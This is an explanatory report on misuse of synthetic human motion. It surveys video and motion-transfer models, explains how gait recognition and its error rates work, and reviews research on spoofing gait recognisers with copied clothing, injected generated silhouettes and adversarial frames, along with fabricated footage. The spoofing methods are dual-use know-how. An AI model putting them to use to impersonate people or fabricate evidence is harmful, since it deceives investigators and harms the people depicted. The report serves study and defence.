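# Misuse of synthetic human motion: gait impersonation, fabricated footage and harassment

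## How human motion is synthesised and how it can be misused

Synthetic human motion is human movement generated by software, as video or 3D animation data. Animators, game developers and makers of virtual avatars use it every day. The same software can show a real person walking, fighting or under arrest in a place they never visited. This allows three kinds of misuse: impersonating someone to a system that recognises people by their walk, fabricating security-camera or police footage of an event that never happened, and animating a real person to humiliate or threaten them.

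### Where synthetic motion comes from

A text-to-video model turns a written description into a clip. Most current models start from random noise and refine it in steps into frames that fit the description. Their ability to reproduce human movement comes from the videos in their training data. The clips are now long enough to show a whole incident. Seedance 2.5, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in July 2026, makes 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, and users can extend that to several minutes, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also supply up to 30 images and 10 video clips for the model to follow. Google's newest video model makes 15-second clips, according to Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), and people can try some of its features for free, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026).

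Many people have such tools. Kling, the video service of the Chinese company Kuaishou, passed 100 million users in early June 2026, up from 60 million at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026). The output still has faults that a careful viewer can catch. In DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a November 2026 hands-on comparison of four models, working creators complain that the lead character's face changes between shots, noodles twist oddly on the chopsticks, and shop signs carry garbled characters. The testers thought fight scenes were the easiest to recognise as fake because the blows tend to lack force.

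Motion transfer software takes a reference image of one person and a driving video of another, and produces a clip in which the person in the image performs the movements from the video. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-Animate-2*, describe such a system from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a lighter version fast enough for live streaming. They also promise to release the main model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run a model on their own hardware. Someone running downloaded weights is not bound by the limits that a hosted service can set on whose picture it accepts. Google Vids, for example, builds a moving avatar from one selfie and a short voice recording, but only of the account holder, as Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*.

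Early systems animated either the face or the body. Newer ones animate the body, face and hands together, including the commercial tool described in *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* (2026), by Kuaishou's Kling Team. The team asked people to compare its clips with a rival's on 150 pairs of reference image and driving video. It then divided the number of "better or same" verdicts by the number of "worse or same" ones, so a ratio of 1 means a tie. Against Dreamina, the ratio was 3.33 for visual quality but 1.05 for the accuracy of the body movement. In this test, which the company ran on its own product, viewers clearly preferred the look of Kling's clips but judged the body movement about equally accurate in both.

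In 3D animation, the motion exists first as data, the positions of the joints over time, without a face, clothes or background. An animator attaches the data to a digital character and renders the result from any angle. One source of such data is motion capture, in which cameras track a performer's body, usually with the help of markers, and the data records how that person moved. The other is a text-to-motion model. *MMotion* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as synthesising realistic human motion from a description in ordinary language. The Chinese company Tencent trained the model in *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) on more than 3,000 hours of motion, covered over 200 categories of movement and released the model openly. That is very little training data compared with the supply of ordinary video. According to *MoVT* (2026), the shortage of 3D training data is the main reason text-to-motion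 models still respond poorly to varied, free-form requests.

### How software recognises a walk

Gait recognition automatically identifies people by how they walk, usually from video. It works at a distance, on footage too coarse to show a face, and with little cooperation from the walker. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into five steps. First, a camera records people walking. Second, detection and tracking software isolates one walker (research datasets also label the sequence with identity, viewpoint and clothing). Third, the system converts the frames into a simpler representation of the body. Fourth, a neural network condenses this representation into a set of numbers, which should be similar for two walks by the same person and different for walks by different people. Fifth, the system compares these numbers with those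 stored for enrolled people and ranks those people by similarity.

How a gait recognition system represents a walk determines what an impostor would have to copy. For two decades the most common representation was the silhouette, the outline of the walking body in each frame, without colour or texture. A silhouette still shows the person's build and items such as a long coat or a bag. Skeleton data records only the positions of the joints over time, so it should vary less with clothes and camera angle, but only if the software locates the joints accurately, which is hard with poor footage. Other systems use the full-colour video, which contains the most information but also carries the greatest risk that the network learns to recognise clothing, such as a red jacket, rather than gait.

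DeAndres-Tame, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Visual Realism Enough?* that appearance-based recognisers, which include both silhouette and full-colour systems, often rely more on shape and clothing than on movement. Ordinary accuracy tests support this. In *Silhouette-based Gait Foundation Model*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2025) list results on an indoor dataset for DeepGaitV2, a widely used silhouette recogniser. DeepGaitV2 ranked the right person first for 93.8% of walks in normal clothing and for 61.3% after the walkers had changed clothes.

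Police and courts also use forensic gait analysis, in which an expert compares a suspect's walk with that of a person in footage. The expert may do this by eye or with software like that just described.

### How often a recogniser errs

A gait system can perform verification, which checks whether a walk matches that of one enrolled person, or identification, which looks for the closest match among everyone enrolled.

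Verification needs a threshold: the system accepts any comparison that scores above it. Suppose that researchers run 100 genuine attempts, in which people walk as themselves, and 100 impostor attempts, in which the system compares a walk with somebody else's record. With invented numbers, the results at two thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Genuine attempts rejected | Impostor attempts accepted | False rejection rate | False accept rate |
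|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 12 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 12% | 2% |

The false accept rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system wrongly accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it wrongly refuses. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate and raises the false rejection rate. The two rates are equal at a threshold between 0.60 and 0.70. If both are 7% there, the equal error rate is 7%. Researchers like this measure because it summarises a system's performance in one number. A system can run at a different threshold, and one that guards a door would probably use a stricter one.

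Even a low false accept rate produces many false matches in a large search. At 2%, comparing one walk with the records of 10,000 strangers would produce about 200. The impostors in a standard test are also just other people walking in their own way, so a test of spoofing (making a biometric system accept one person, or a fake, as another person) has to run the attack and measure how far the false accept rate rises at the same threshold. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time at the 0.60 setting in the table has achieved nothing, because strangers who make no effort are accepted just as often.

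The usual measure for identification is rank-1 accuracy, which is how often the system's first guess among the enrolled people is correct. If 100 enrolled people walk past and the top-ranked name is right for 73 of them, rank-1 accuracy is 73%. Because the system always ranks someone first, a passer-by who was never enrolled also gets a best match. Shen and colleagues list determining whether the walker is in the database at all among the less studied problems.

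Rank-1 figures also depend heavily on where the footage comes from. After training on a large laboratory dataset, DeepGaitV2 scored 91.7% on new people from that dataset but 28.5% on Gait3D, which has 1,000 test subjects filmed in a supermarket. Ye and colleagues trained a much larger model on more than two million walking sequences, including unlabelled walks from both collections. Without fine-tuning for either, it scored 48.0% on the supermarket footage and 64.5% on the laboratory dataset. That was a record for this kind of test in late 2025, but the model's first guess was still wrong for about half of the supermarket walks.

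### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

Attackers can spoof a biometric system at two points. In a presentation attack, they deceive the camera or sensor from in front of it, which for gait could mean wearing the target's coat or imitating the target's stride. In an injection attack, they replace the sensor's signal with false data, such as a synthetic clip in place of the live feed. In face checks, a test for a live person can catch a photo or mask held up to the lens, but the same system may accept forged video that arrives by another route, according to *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance*, from the security site NHIMG. Biometric Update's *NIST finalizes first full Digital Identity Guidelines update since 2017* reports that the 2025 revision of the US government's digital identity guidelines adds controls against injection attacks that deliver deepfakes.

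These rules cover checks in which a person proves who they are, mostly with their face, rather than gait cameras in a street or station. The distinction between presentation and injection attacks still applies to gait cameras, because the two require different resources. A presentation attack requires someone to walk in front of the camera, while an injection attack requires access to the camera, the connection or the software behind it. Video generators matter mainly for injection, because they produce files and it is hard to imagine anyone fooling a corridor camera with a life-sized screen. If an investigator unknowingly ran a fabricated recording through gait software, the effect would be much the same as an injection, without anyone having broken into a camera.

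### Whom each misuse deceives or hurts

Gait impersonation deceives a recognition system. It succeeds when the match score crosses a threshold or the system ranks the impersonated person first, and no human needs to watch the footage.

Fabricated footage succeeds when a viewer or a court believes it. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 generated clips to 87 people without professional experience of AI or video production. The participants judged 60% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised as generated 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but 43% of the text-to-video clips. The models may explain this gap, because the study used a different model for each method, with six clips from each.

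A larger comparison suggests that they do explain a good part of it. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the same text prompts and the same opening frames from real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, then asked 20 reviewers to label the results real, generated or uncertain. The reviewers labelled clips from LTX, an openly available model, as generated 64.6% of the time. They labelled clips from Seedance 2.0, the predecessor of ByteDance's current model, as generated 40.7% of the time and as real 51.9% of the time. They labelled genuine footage as real only 71.9% of the time. Neither study looked at human movement separately, and people who see a clip in a news feed, with a caption and no warning, may well do worse.

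The same reviewers labelled genuine footage as generated in 22.8% of their judgments. Such doubt helps anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. Lawyers call it the deepfake defence when a party to a case claims that genuine evidence against them was made or altered by AI. One response is provenance, a verifiable record of where a file came from and how it changed. The open standard Content Credentials (C2PA) attaches this record to media files in signed form. Another response is watermarking, which puts a signal in generated content so that software can recognise its origin later.

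A sexual or degrading clip used to harass a real person can harm them even if every viewer knows that a machine made it. An "AI-generated" label would remove most of the effect of a fake arrest video, but it might not help a harassment victim.

Success at one of these misuses is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. A photograph contains no gait, so when motion transfer makes the person in it walk, the stride comes from the performer in the driving video. The *Kling-MotionControl Technical Report* describes a system deliberately trained to separate the movement from that performer's physique. Few viewers would notice, because few people know how a politician or a stranger walks, and a clip can convince them without reproducing anyone's gait. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues found such a mismatch between appearance and gait when they ran animated clips through gait recognisers. Conversely,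 motion capture could record a person's stride faithfully, but a viewer who saw only the moving joints would have no face to recognise.

An appearance-based recogniser may accept a clip, or a person in borrowed clothes, because the outline matches the target's, even if the walk is quite different. A reported spoofing success is hard to interpret without knowing which representation the recogniser used and whether the attacker had a photograph of the target, a video of them walking or access to the recogniser itself.

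## Experiments in impersonating a walk, from copied clothing to generated silhouettes

The oldest attack on gait recognition is for one person to watch another and try to walk the same way, which requires no software. Researchers first tested it on systems that use a body-worn motion sensor instead of a camera. The sensor measures the body's acceleration during each step but not its clothing or outline, so the impostor has only the movement to copy.

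### Learning someone else's walk

Gafurov, Snekkenes and Bours (2007), in *Spoof Attacks on Gait Authentication System*, attached a sensor to the hips of 100 people and collected 760 walks. When everyone walked naturally, the equal error rate was about 13%, which is poor for an authentication system. Gafurov and Snekkenes (2009), in *Gait Recognition Using Wearable Motion Recording Sensors*, describe the study's imitation test in detail. The researchers put 90 people into pairs of friends, classmates or colleagues of the same sex and similar age, height and weight. Each person studied their partner's walk by eye and made four attempts to reproduce it. The system accepted imitated walks about as often as it accepted the ordinary walks of other people.

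Two further tests involved no acting. In one, the system compared each person's natural walk only with the most similar walk among the other enrolled people. False accepts rose so sharply that Gafurov and Snekkenes call impostors with this knowledge a serious threat. In the other, the system confused people of the same sex more often than people of different sexes. An impostor therefore gained more from choosing the right victim than from copying the victim's walk. However, finding the closest match would seem to require the stored records, or at least sensor recordings of many candidates.

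*Gait Mimicking* (Mjaaland, 2009), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested whether practice would help imitators, since those in the 2007 study were amateurs with four tries each. It used a better recognition system, with an equal error rate of 6.2% among 50 people. Seven people trained to walk like a chosen victim, one of them for longer than the rest, using video and statistical scores to see how close they had come. Six of the seven reached a plateau and fell back whenever they tried to improve on it. An attack could succeed only if the imitator's plateau was close enough to the victim's walk for the system to accept it, and practice did little to move the plateau. Mjaaland concluded that such training was not nearly effective enough to threaten gait biometrics. The group was small, and a gifted mimic might do better, but the result fits the earlier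 finding that imitators have an advantage if they already resemble the victim.

Designers of newer systems still plan for imitation. *SyncGait* (2025) proposes gait as a way for a delivery drone to verify the person collecting a parcel, and its list of threats includes an attacker who secretly films the customer and learns to copy their walk by trial and error. Imitation alone would not be enough, because the attacker would first have to take over the customer's device or relay its radio signals to the drone. The paper leaves out robots that reproduce a person's gait, on the grounds that they are too slow to respond and too expensive for now.

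### Copying the clothes instead

A camera gives an impostor more to copy, because a silhouette also shows clothing. *Can gait biometrics be spoofed?* (Hadid, Bustard and Nixon, 2012) was the first paper to investigate clothing as a way to spoof gait recognition from video. The study was part of TABULA RASA, a European Union project on attacks against biometric systems, and used recordings from the University of Southampton and recognition software from the University of Oulu in Finland.

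The attack is a simple presentation attack in which the impostor dresses like the target and walks past the cameras. *Non-ICAO Biometric Databases of Spoofing Attacks*, the project's description of its data by Riera, Soria-Frisch and colleagues (2011), explains the choice. Southampton filmed people in a tunnel with several synchronised cameras, and nobody could easily fool all of them at once by replaying a recording. Clothes are easy to change, but they can only add bulk, so a large person would struggle to pass for a small one.

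Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues (2013) give the fullest results in *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*. To measure ordinary performance, they took nine recordings of each of 113 people, using one to enrol the person and eight for testing. This produced 904 genuine attempts and 101,248 impostor attempts, in which people walked as themselves. The equal error rate was 4%.

For the attack, 22 people walked through the same tunnel in their normal clothes and then again with white overalls over them. The researchers compared each person's walks in overalls with everyone else's walks in overalls, as if each had managed to dress exactly like the others. According to Riera and colleagues, the participants were told only to walk normally, and nobody copied another person's stride.

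The equal error rate rose from 4% to 28%. Hadid and colleagues describe this as "a small advantage" for the attacker, which understates the effect. At a threshold that rejects 10% of genuine users, the system would accept at most 4% of impostors in the ordinary test, because that threshold is stricter than the one at which both error rates were 4%. When impostors wore the same clothing as their targets, the system accepted about 60% of them, and when each impostor also had a target of similar build, it accepted about 80%.

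Riera and colleagues write that the researchers judged "similar build" by the system's errors, picking for each volunteer the person it most often mistook for them. No one measured the volunteers. The 80% figure is therefore close to a worst case for this group of 22. A real impostor would have to judge the resemblance by eye or obtain the system's scores, but an organisation with thousands of enrolled people would offer a far wider choice of victims than 21 colleagues.

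The overalls probably also made the attack easier than usual. They covered most of the body and were the same for everyone, and both the target and the impostor wore them when their walks were recorded. Someone copying an office worker's jacket and trousers would need to know roughly what that worker wore on the day of enrolment. The test is more realistic for places with uniforms. Hadid and colleagues mention hospitals, research sites and banks, where an intruder might have to wear the uniform anyway to avoid attention from guards watching the security cameras.

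Other recognition systems shared the Oulu software's weakness. A handbook chapter, *Gait Anti-spoofing* (2014), covers two systems, each with its threshold set at the equal error rate. When impostors both copied clothing and chose their target, the false accept rate rose from 5% to between 60% and 95%. *Gait biometrics under spoofing attacks* (Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues, 2015) also tested two recognition methods on the Southampton recordings.

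The same group tried to counter impersonation by changing the recogniser. The original Oulu system divided the body into four regions and learned which features to use from ordinary walks alone, with no examples of impostors in disguise. The revised version divided the body into ten horizontal bands and kept their measurements separate, so that the parts most altered by clothing would not affect the rest. It also replaced the trained decision rule with a simpler comparison. The handbook chapter reports two countermeasures, one against copied clothing and one against chosen targets.

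| Source and threshold | Attack | False accept rate before | False accept rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadid and colleagues, 10% of genuine users rejected | Copied clothing | about 60% | about 15% |
| Hadid and colleagues, 10% of genuine users rejected | Copied clothing, chosen target | about 80% | about 20% |
| *Gait Anti-spoofing*, ordinary equal error rate | Copied clothing | 40% | 15% |
| *Gait Anti-spoofing*, ordinary equal error rate | Chosen target | 20% | 2.5% |

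These are large improvements, and the last one brings false accepts below the 5% that the systems allowed without any attack. But an entry system that accepts one in five well-prepared impostors still needs a second check, such as a card or a guard. The ten-band version also became slightly less accurate on ordinary walks. Hadid and colleagues tested it on the same 22 people and overalls that had exposed the problem, so it might work less well against other kinds of disguise.

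These systems are more than a decade old. Today's recognisers are trained on far more data, but it is not obvious that they would perform much better when everyone wears white overalls. DeepGaitV2, for instance, still loses about a third of its accuracy when walkers change clothes.

### Fake walks inserted behind the camera

With generated video, an impostor does not have to walk in front of the camera. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Gait Recognition Systems via Silhouette Guided GANs*, proposed intercepting the video from an on-site camera and replacing it with a synthetic clip of the target. This injection attack assumes that the attacker controls the connection between camera and recogniser and has footage of the target walking and a picture of the scene that the camera watches. Because the footage supplies the target's own movement, the result is more like a replay on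 a new background than an imitation.

The researchers tested their clips on two published recognisers, GaitSet and CNN-Gait. A later paper, *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020), lists an average success rate of 82% for this attack across 11 camera angles. The walks came from CASIA-B, a research collection of walks by 124 people, many of which later studies reuse. The rate measures only how often the attack works once the fake video has reached the recogniser. Breaking into a guarded camera network is a separate and probably harder problem.

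He and colleagues studied an adversarial attack, in which the attacker makes changes designed to exploit the weaknesses of a particular neural network, in this case GaitSet. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about GaitSet, which few outsiders would, and could insert altered frames into a walk, either in the video or later as finished silhouettes. This is therefore also an injection attack. They tested it on the 50 people in CASIA-B whose walks were not used to train the recogniser.

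When the researchers altered one frame in ten, GaitSet identified the walker as the chosen target in 65.6% of walks in normal clothing. When they altered one in forty, the rate fell to 15.1%. Preventing the system from recognising the walker took much less alteration, because any wrong identification would do. A headline about software that "fools" gait recognition may therefore refer only to hiding the walker's identity, rather than impersonating a particular person.

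The attack was much less effective against a recogniser that the attacker had not studied. He and colleagues tested altered walks on GaitGAN, which averages all the silhouettes in a walk into one image before comparing it. Accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%. Averaging seems to give some protection by accident, since a few odd frames hardly change the mean of a long sequence. But it also discards the timing of the steps, and the averaging systems of the day were less accurate than GaitSet. The test was also a mild one, because it used the walks in which only one frame in forty was altered and measured how often the system missed the right person, not how often it named a chosen target.

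A photograph is much easier to obtain than inside knowledge of a recogniser. In *An Experimental Consideration on Gait Spoofing*, Hirose, Nakamura and colleagues (2023) asked whether one photograph of a person would be enough to fool a gait recogniser. In their scenario, a political opponent posts a fabricated clip of a politician in a compromising place, and a well-meaning member of the public runs it through gait recognition software and gets the politician's name. The attacker has only the photograph and a collection of silhouettes of unrelated people, does not know the recogniser's inner workings and does not tamper with a security camera. The researchers did assume that the attacker could guess which standard summary of a walk the recogniser used.

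The recogniser identified the generated silhouettes as the target 69% of the time. A further processing step raised this to 78%, but made the results much worse at some settings. The recogniser was choosing among 34 people, so random guessing would have picked the target about 3% of the time.

These numbers are striking for a single picture, but the experiment differed greatly from the story about the politician. The 34 people walked on treadmills. The "photo" was a single silhouette frame from the same recordings the researchers had used to build the recogniser, so it was a clean outline, unlike a snapshot from social media. The researchers also fed the fake silhouettes directly to the recogniser, which is the most favourable form of injection. In the imagined scandal, someone would have to turn the silhouettes into a convincing video, and the recogniser's software would have to extract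 the outline again from a compressed copy.

The recogniser also had to choose one of the 34, so a fake needed only to resemble its target more than it resembled the 33 others. A verification system at a door could reject everyone, so the 78% does not measure a fake's chance of getting through.

The experiment does suggest that a recogniser can rely heavily on body shape. The software had only one moment of a step to work from and filled in the rest of the movement from what it had learned about 68 other people, yet the recogniser accepted the result as the target more than two thirds of the time. The test with volunteers in white overalls had shown much the same dependence ten years earlier.

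### Generated gait for training and privacy

Generated silhouettes also have uses unrelated to impersonation. Gait researchers are short of data, since they need many people filmed from many angles, in different clothes, with and without bags. *GaitCrafter* (Mitra and Rawat, 2025) generates silhouette sequences to fill some of these gaps. It can produce new walks for people in the training data or mix several identities into a person who does not exist.

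Mitra and Rawat trained a recogniser on the real walks of 74 people from CASIA-B, then on the same walks plus those of invented people, and found small gains. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.6% for walkers in coats and from 94.3% to 94.9% for walkers with bags, but fell from 97.2% to 97.1% for ordinary walks. With real data from only about a fifth of the people, the invented walkers helped more with coats, raising accuracy from 58.2% to 61.0%, but lowered it by nearly two points in each of the other conditions. With the full dataset, adding extra walks for the real people was less useful than adding invented people.

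A recogniser that copes better with a new coat may depend less on the coat, which might make copied clothing less effective. This is only a possibility, because Mitra and Rawat measured recognition rather than resistance to spoofing. Their software is also clearly relevant to misuse, because they designed it to preserve a known person's identity in newly generated walks. It can do this only for people whose recorded walks it has already learned from, which requires much more than one photograph.

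Impersonation can also protect privacy. A gait recogniser can identify people from their silhouettes, which hospitals and laboratories may share in the belief that removing faces and colours has made the data anonymous. In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) alter a recorded walk so that a recogniser no longer links it to the original person and tends to match it to a chosen substitute. They argue that making the walk resemble a substitute's keeps the altered body looking more natural than only making it differ from the original.

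The experiment used 120 pairings between 15 people and two substitutes from CASIA-B, and tested the altered walks on three recognisers. Unlike the attacker in the 2020 study, the software had no access to the recogniser being tested and relied on others trained on different footage. On average, the recognisers matched the altered walk to the chosen substitute 47.5% of the time, ranging from 32.5% for one recogniser to 56.7% for DeepGaitV2. Their accuracy in identifying the original walker fell from 87.2% to 20.0%.

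Here, too, hiding was easier than impersonating. A version of the software that only made walks less like their owners' cut correct identification to 7.8% and never produced a match with the substitute. Its silhouettes also looked less natural, which is a drawback if a doctor wants to study them.

Duan and colleagues also tested a defence that a recogniser could apply to incoming data. Real silhouettes should be pure black and white, but files often contain faint greys that can hide an alteration. Forcing every pixel to black or white reduced the rate of matches with the substitute only from 52.5% to 47.5%. Most of the effect must therefore have come from changes to the visible shape of the body, so simple cleaning of the input would not stop a similar attack.

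GaitProtector still has considerable drawbacks as a privacy tool. In a separate test on walks recorded for scoliosis screening, a program that classifies curvature of the spine was right for 91.4% of the original walks and 74.2% of the protected ones. A rival method did worse, at 59.3%, but a loss of 17 points would be hard to accept in a clinic. GaitProtector also takes about three minutes to process 30 frames on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for preparing a dataset but too slow for replacing a live camera feed.

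If the substitute is a real person who knows nothing about the project, a recogniser may identify the protected files as that person. Duan and colleagues recommend using consenting volunteers or synthetic figures instead, and checking for false matches before releasing the data. They describe the software as a defensive tool and oppose its use for real-world impersonation. An attacker with a similar program would still need silhouettes of the target walking and a way to submit the altered file to the recogniser.

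### From the laboratory to a working camera

Researchers staged all of these attacks themselves, with volunteers or stored recordings. The results show that several recognisers can be spoofed under stated conditions, but not how often, if ever, anyone has spoofed a system in use. The politician in the Osaka scenario and the intruder in a hospital uniform are both hypothetical.

Real cases would be hard to count because the system logs a successful spoof as an ordinary match. Nobody would have reason to investigate unless they noticed that the person named was elsewhere or saw a stranger in the footage. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak reassurance, particularly where a system runs without human review.

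Copying clothing remains the most practical of the tested methods for an outsider. It costs little and requires no network access, and a uniform may help an intruder even where there is no gait camera. However, the impostor risks being recognised by guards, face recognition systems or anyone who knows the real employee. The digital methods avoid that risk but require the attacker to gain access to the camera system's data or persuade someone to analyse a planted file.

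In the digital experiments of 2019, 2020 and 2023, researchers used software built specifically to deceive a gait recogniser. Someone fabricating a clip today would more likely start with a photograph and an existing animation model. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues tested this combination with four such models in 2025.

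## Do AI-animated videos reproduce a person's gait?

In a study published in December 2025, DeAndres-Tame and colleagues tested whether motion transfer preserves a person's gait. They used four openly available animation models: AnimateAnyone, MagicAnimate, UniAnimate and MTVCrafter. Each model made 1,000 clips under each of four conditions, for a total of 16,000.

Four gait recognisers then processed each clip to identify the person in it. BigGait uses full-colour video, DeepGaitV2 uses silhouettes, SkeletonGait uses skeleton data, and SkeletonGait++ combines skeletons and silhouettes. If a clip reproduces a person's appearance but not their gait, BigGait may still identify them, but SkeletonGait should perform poorly.

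In the re-creation task, the picture and the driving video showed the same person. A perfect model would reproduce that person's walk, and the recognisers would do as well on its clips as on real footage. In the transfer task, the picture showed one person and the driving video showed another person walking. A recogniser could identify either the pictured person or the walker, and the researchers counted both outcomes. If the model had copied the gait, a recogniser that relied on gait would identify the walker.

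The table gives rank-1 accuracy, in percent, for the two most different models. All clips come from SUSTech1K, the easier of the study's two research collections.

| Clips | Person counted as the right answer | Full colour (BigGait) | Silhouettes (DeepGaitV2) | Skeletons (SkeletonGait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | Walker | 96.3 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Re-creation, AnimateAnyone | Walker | 87.5 | 26.7 | 14.1 |
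| Re-creation, MagicAnimate | Walker | 75.8 | 58.9 | 54.5 |
| Transfer, AnimateAnyone | Pictured person | 86.1 | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| Transfer, AnimateAnyone | Walker | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Transfer, MagicAnimate | Pictured person | 61.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Transfer, MagicAnimate | Walker | 0.6 | 6.9 | 22.7 |

### Re-creating a person's own walk

In full colour, AnimateAnyone's clips were almost as recognisable as real footage, but their score dropped to 26.7% on silhouettes and 14.1% on skeletons. Real footage lost little when the researchers reduced it in the same way, so the joints alone contain enough information to identify most of these people. Most of that information was missing from AnimateAnyone's clips, so the full-colour score alone is a misleading measure of how well the model copied gait.

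Of the four models, MagicAnimate scored lowest in full colour but highest on silhouettes and skeletons. On skeletons, UniAnimate scored 35.4% and MTVCrafter 15.9%.

Some of the loss on silhouettes comes from errors in body shape rather than movement. Most of the models, though not MagicAnimate, made people noticeably wider than they were, and some clips contained invented accessories or limbs. These errors could also mislead the software that locates the joints, so the skeleton scores may slightly overstate how badly the models copied the walk.

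Ordinary measures of picture quality would not have revealed the problem. On a standard score for similarity to the original frames, where 1 means identical, the four models ranged only from 0.77 to 0.82. AnimateAnyone scored lowest, although BigGait recognised its clips best.

The researchers repeated the task with pictures whose pose did not match the start of the driving video. The full-colour scores changed by less than five points. MagicAnimate's skeleton score fell from 54.5% to 50.2%, and MTVCrafter's from 15.9% to 10.0%. AnimateAnyone's results in this condition look unreliable. DeepGaitV2 ranked the right person first for exactly 20% of its clips and in the top five for exactly 30%, while SkeletonGait ranked the right person first for 14.29%, or one in seven. Such simple fractions would be odd coincidences with 1,000 clips, so the recognisers probably processed far fewer.

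### One person's picture with another's walk

When AnimateAnyone animated a picture of a person with that person's own walk, the gait recogniser BigGait identified them in 87.5% of clips. Using a stranger's walk made almost no difference: BigGait still identified the pictured person in 86.1% of clips, and identified the stranger in only 0.2%.

SkeletonGait should be better at identifying the walker because its input excludes faces and clothes. It was better on MagicAnimate's clips, matching 22.7% to the walker and 2.3% to the pictured person. For UniAnimate, the figures were 10.0% and 4.6%. For the other two models, it matched less than 2% of clips to the walker and about 7% to the pictured person.

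That 7% is surprising, because a still picture doesn't show how a person walks. SkeletonGait was presumably using static features that skeleton data still records, such as limb length or shoulder width.

The same explanation could account for part of MagicAnimate's 22.7%. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues treat that figure as proof that the model transferred the movement, but a model may also give the pictured person the walker's proportions. *WeLike2Party! In-Context Motion Transfer for Multi-Human Image Animation* (2026) reports this fault in another model, MultiAnimate. A skeleton match with the walker is therefore good evidence that the video reproduces something of the walker's body, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the gait.

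### Did the generators fail, or the recogniser?

The study indicates that these generators mostly fail to copy gait, with MagicAnimate a partial exception. It also indicates that a full-colour recogniser can still identify the pictured person, because it relies on appearance.

One of these conclusions weakens the evidence for the other. If a clip preserves hardly any of the walker's gait, no recogniser could identify the walker from it, so BigGait's 0.2% for AnimateAnyone is weak evidence of a flaw in BigGait. MagicAnimate's clips are a fairer test, since SkeletonGait identified the walker in almost a quarter of them. BigGait identified the walker in 0.6% of those clips and the pictured person in 61.0%. This suggests that BigGait relied on appearance even when some of the walker's gait was present.

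BigGait may not ignore movement altogether. Its match with the person in MagicAnimate's pictures was 75.8% when they were animated with their own walk and 61.0% with someone else's, a larger drop than with AnimateAnyone. Changes in body shape could also explain the drop. DeAndres-Tame and colleagues conclude that the best full-colour gait recognisers work mainly as re-identification software, which matches people across cameras by appearance. They may be right, but BigGait is the only full-colour recogniser they tested.

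The third condition of the re-creation task used CCGR-MINI, a collection with extreme viewing angles and moving cameras. All the generators did badly. AnimateAnyone scored highest in full colour, at 12.0%, and the four ranged from 2.8% to 3.5% on skeletons. The researchers see a large gap in the generators' ability to handle difficult conditions. However, BigGait identified the right person in only 22.6% of the real footage, and SkeletonGait in only 5.8%. SkeletonGait fails so often on real walks that its scores reveal little about the quality of fake ones. Its scores for MagicAnimate and AnimateAnyone barely differed, although the two had been 40 points apart on the easier collection.

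The recogniser had to pick one of the enrolled people and had no acceptance threshold, so 86.1% is not the chance of getting past a gait camera. The result is more relevant to an investigator who runs a clip through software and reads the top name on the list.

Such an investigator could easily count the same evidence twice. A viewer can identify the politician in a fabricated clip by face alone. If a full-colour recogniser then gives the same name, this looks like independent confirmation from the walk, but the software may have relied on the appearance that the forger copied from a photograph. A skeleton recogniser would be less likely to match the clip to the politician, but a failed match would not show that the clip was fake, because such recognisers often fail on genuine footage from a difficult camera.

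### Newer generators

The four models are old by the standards of late 2026. AnimateAnyone, for example, appeared at a conference in 2024. Newer systems copy movement in more detail, so the finding that generators lose a person's gait may not last.

Most tests of newer animation models do not measure whether they reproduce a person's gait. *Compact Motion Embeddings for Feed-forward Unified Human Animation* (2026) compares several models, including Alibaba's Wan-Animate and a later version of UniAnimate, on video quality and on errors in expression and body movement. *HumanScore* (2026) rates whether the movement in generated videos is biomechanically plausible. If a generator gave everyone the same walk, the movement could still be plausible. A small average error in joint positions is more informative, but the generator could still have lost the small differences that distinguish one person's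 walk from another's.

The closest 2026 evidence comes from researchers who want to remove identifiable gait from video. Their software replaces the people in a video with invented ones who perform the same actions, so that hospitals, for example, can share footage for research. This resembles the transfer task, except that the person shown does not exist and the identity at risk is that of the person who walked in the original video.

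*ReGenHuman* (Sun, Barkataki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Stanford University. The generator receives only structural information, such as the person's pose, and none of the original person's pixels. This removed the person's looks, as measured by re-identification software. On a standard set of walking videos, the software found the right person for 3.2% of the altered clips, and for 1.4% when the person had also changed clothes. When only the face was blurred, those figures were 100% and 86.6%.

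But the pose still came from the original person, so a gait recogniser might identify them. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative Video Anonymization* with up to 50 clips of people filmed by others. They gave a silhouette recogniser the first half of an original clip and checked whether it could find the second half of the same clip among the altered ones.

| Version of the clips | Gait rank-1 accuracy |
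|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% |
| UniVideo, a general video editor | 72.3% |
| ReGenHuman | 70.2% |
| MOSAIC, the team's own system | 42.6% |

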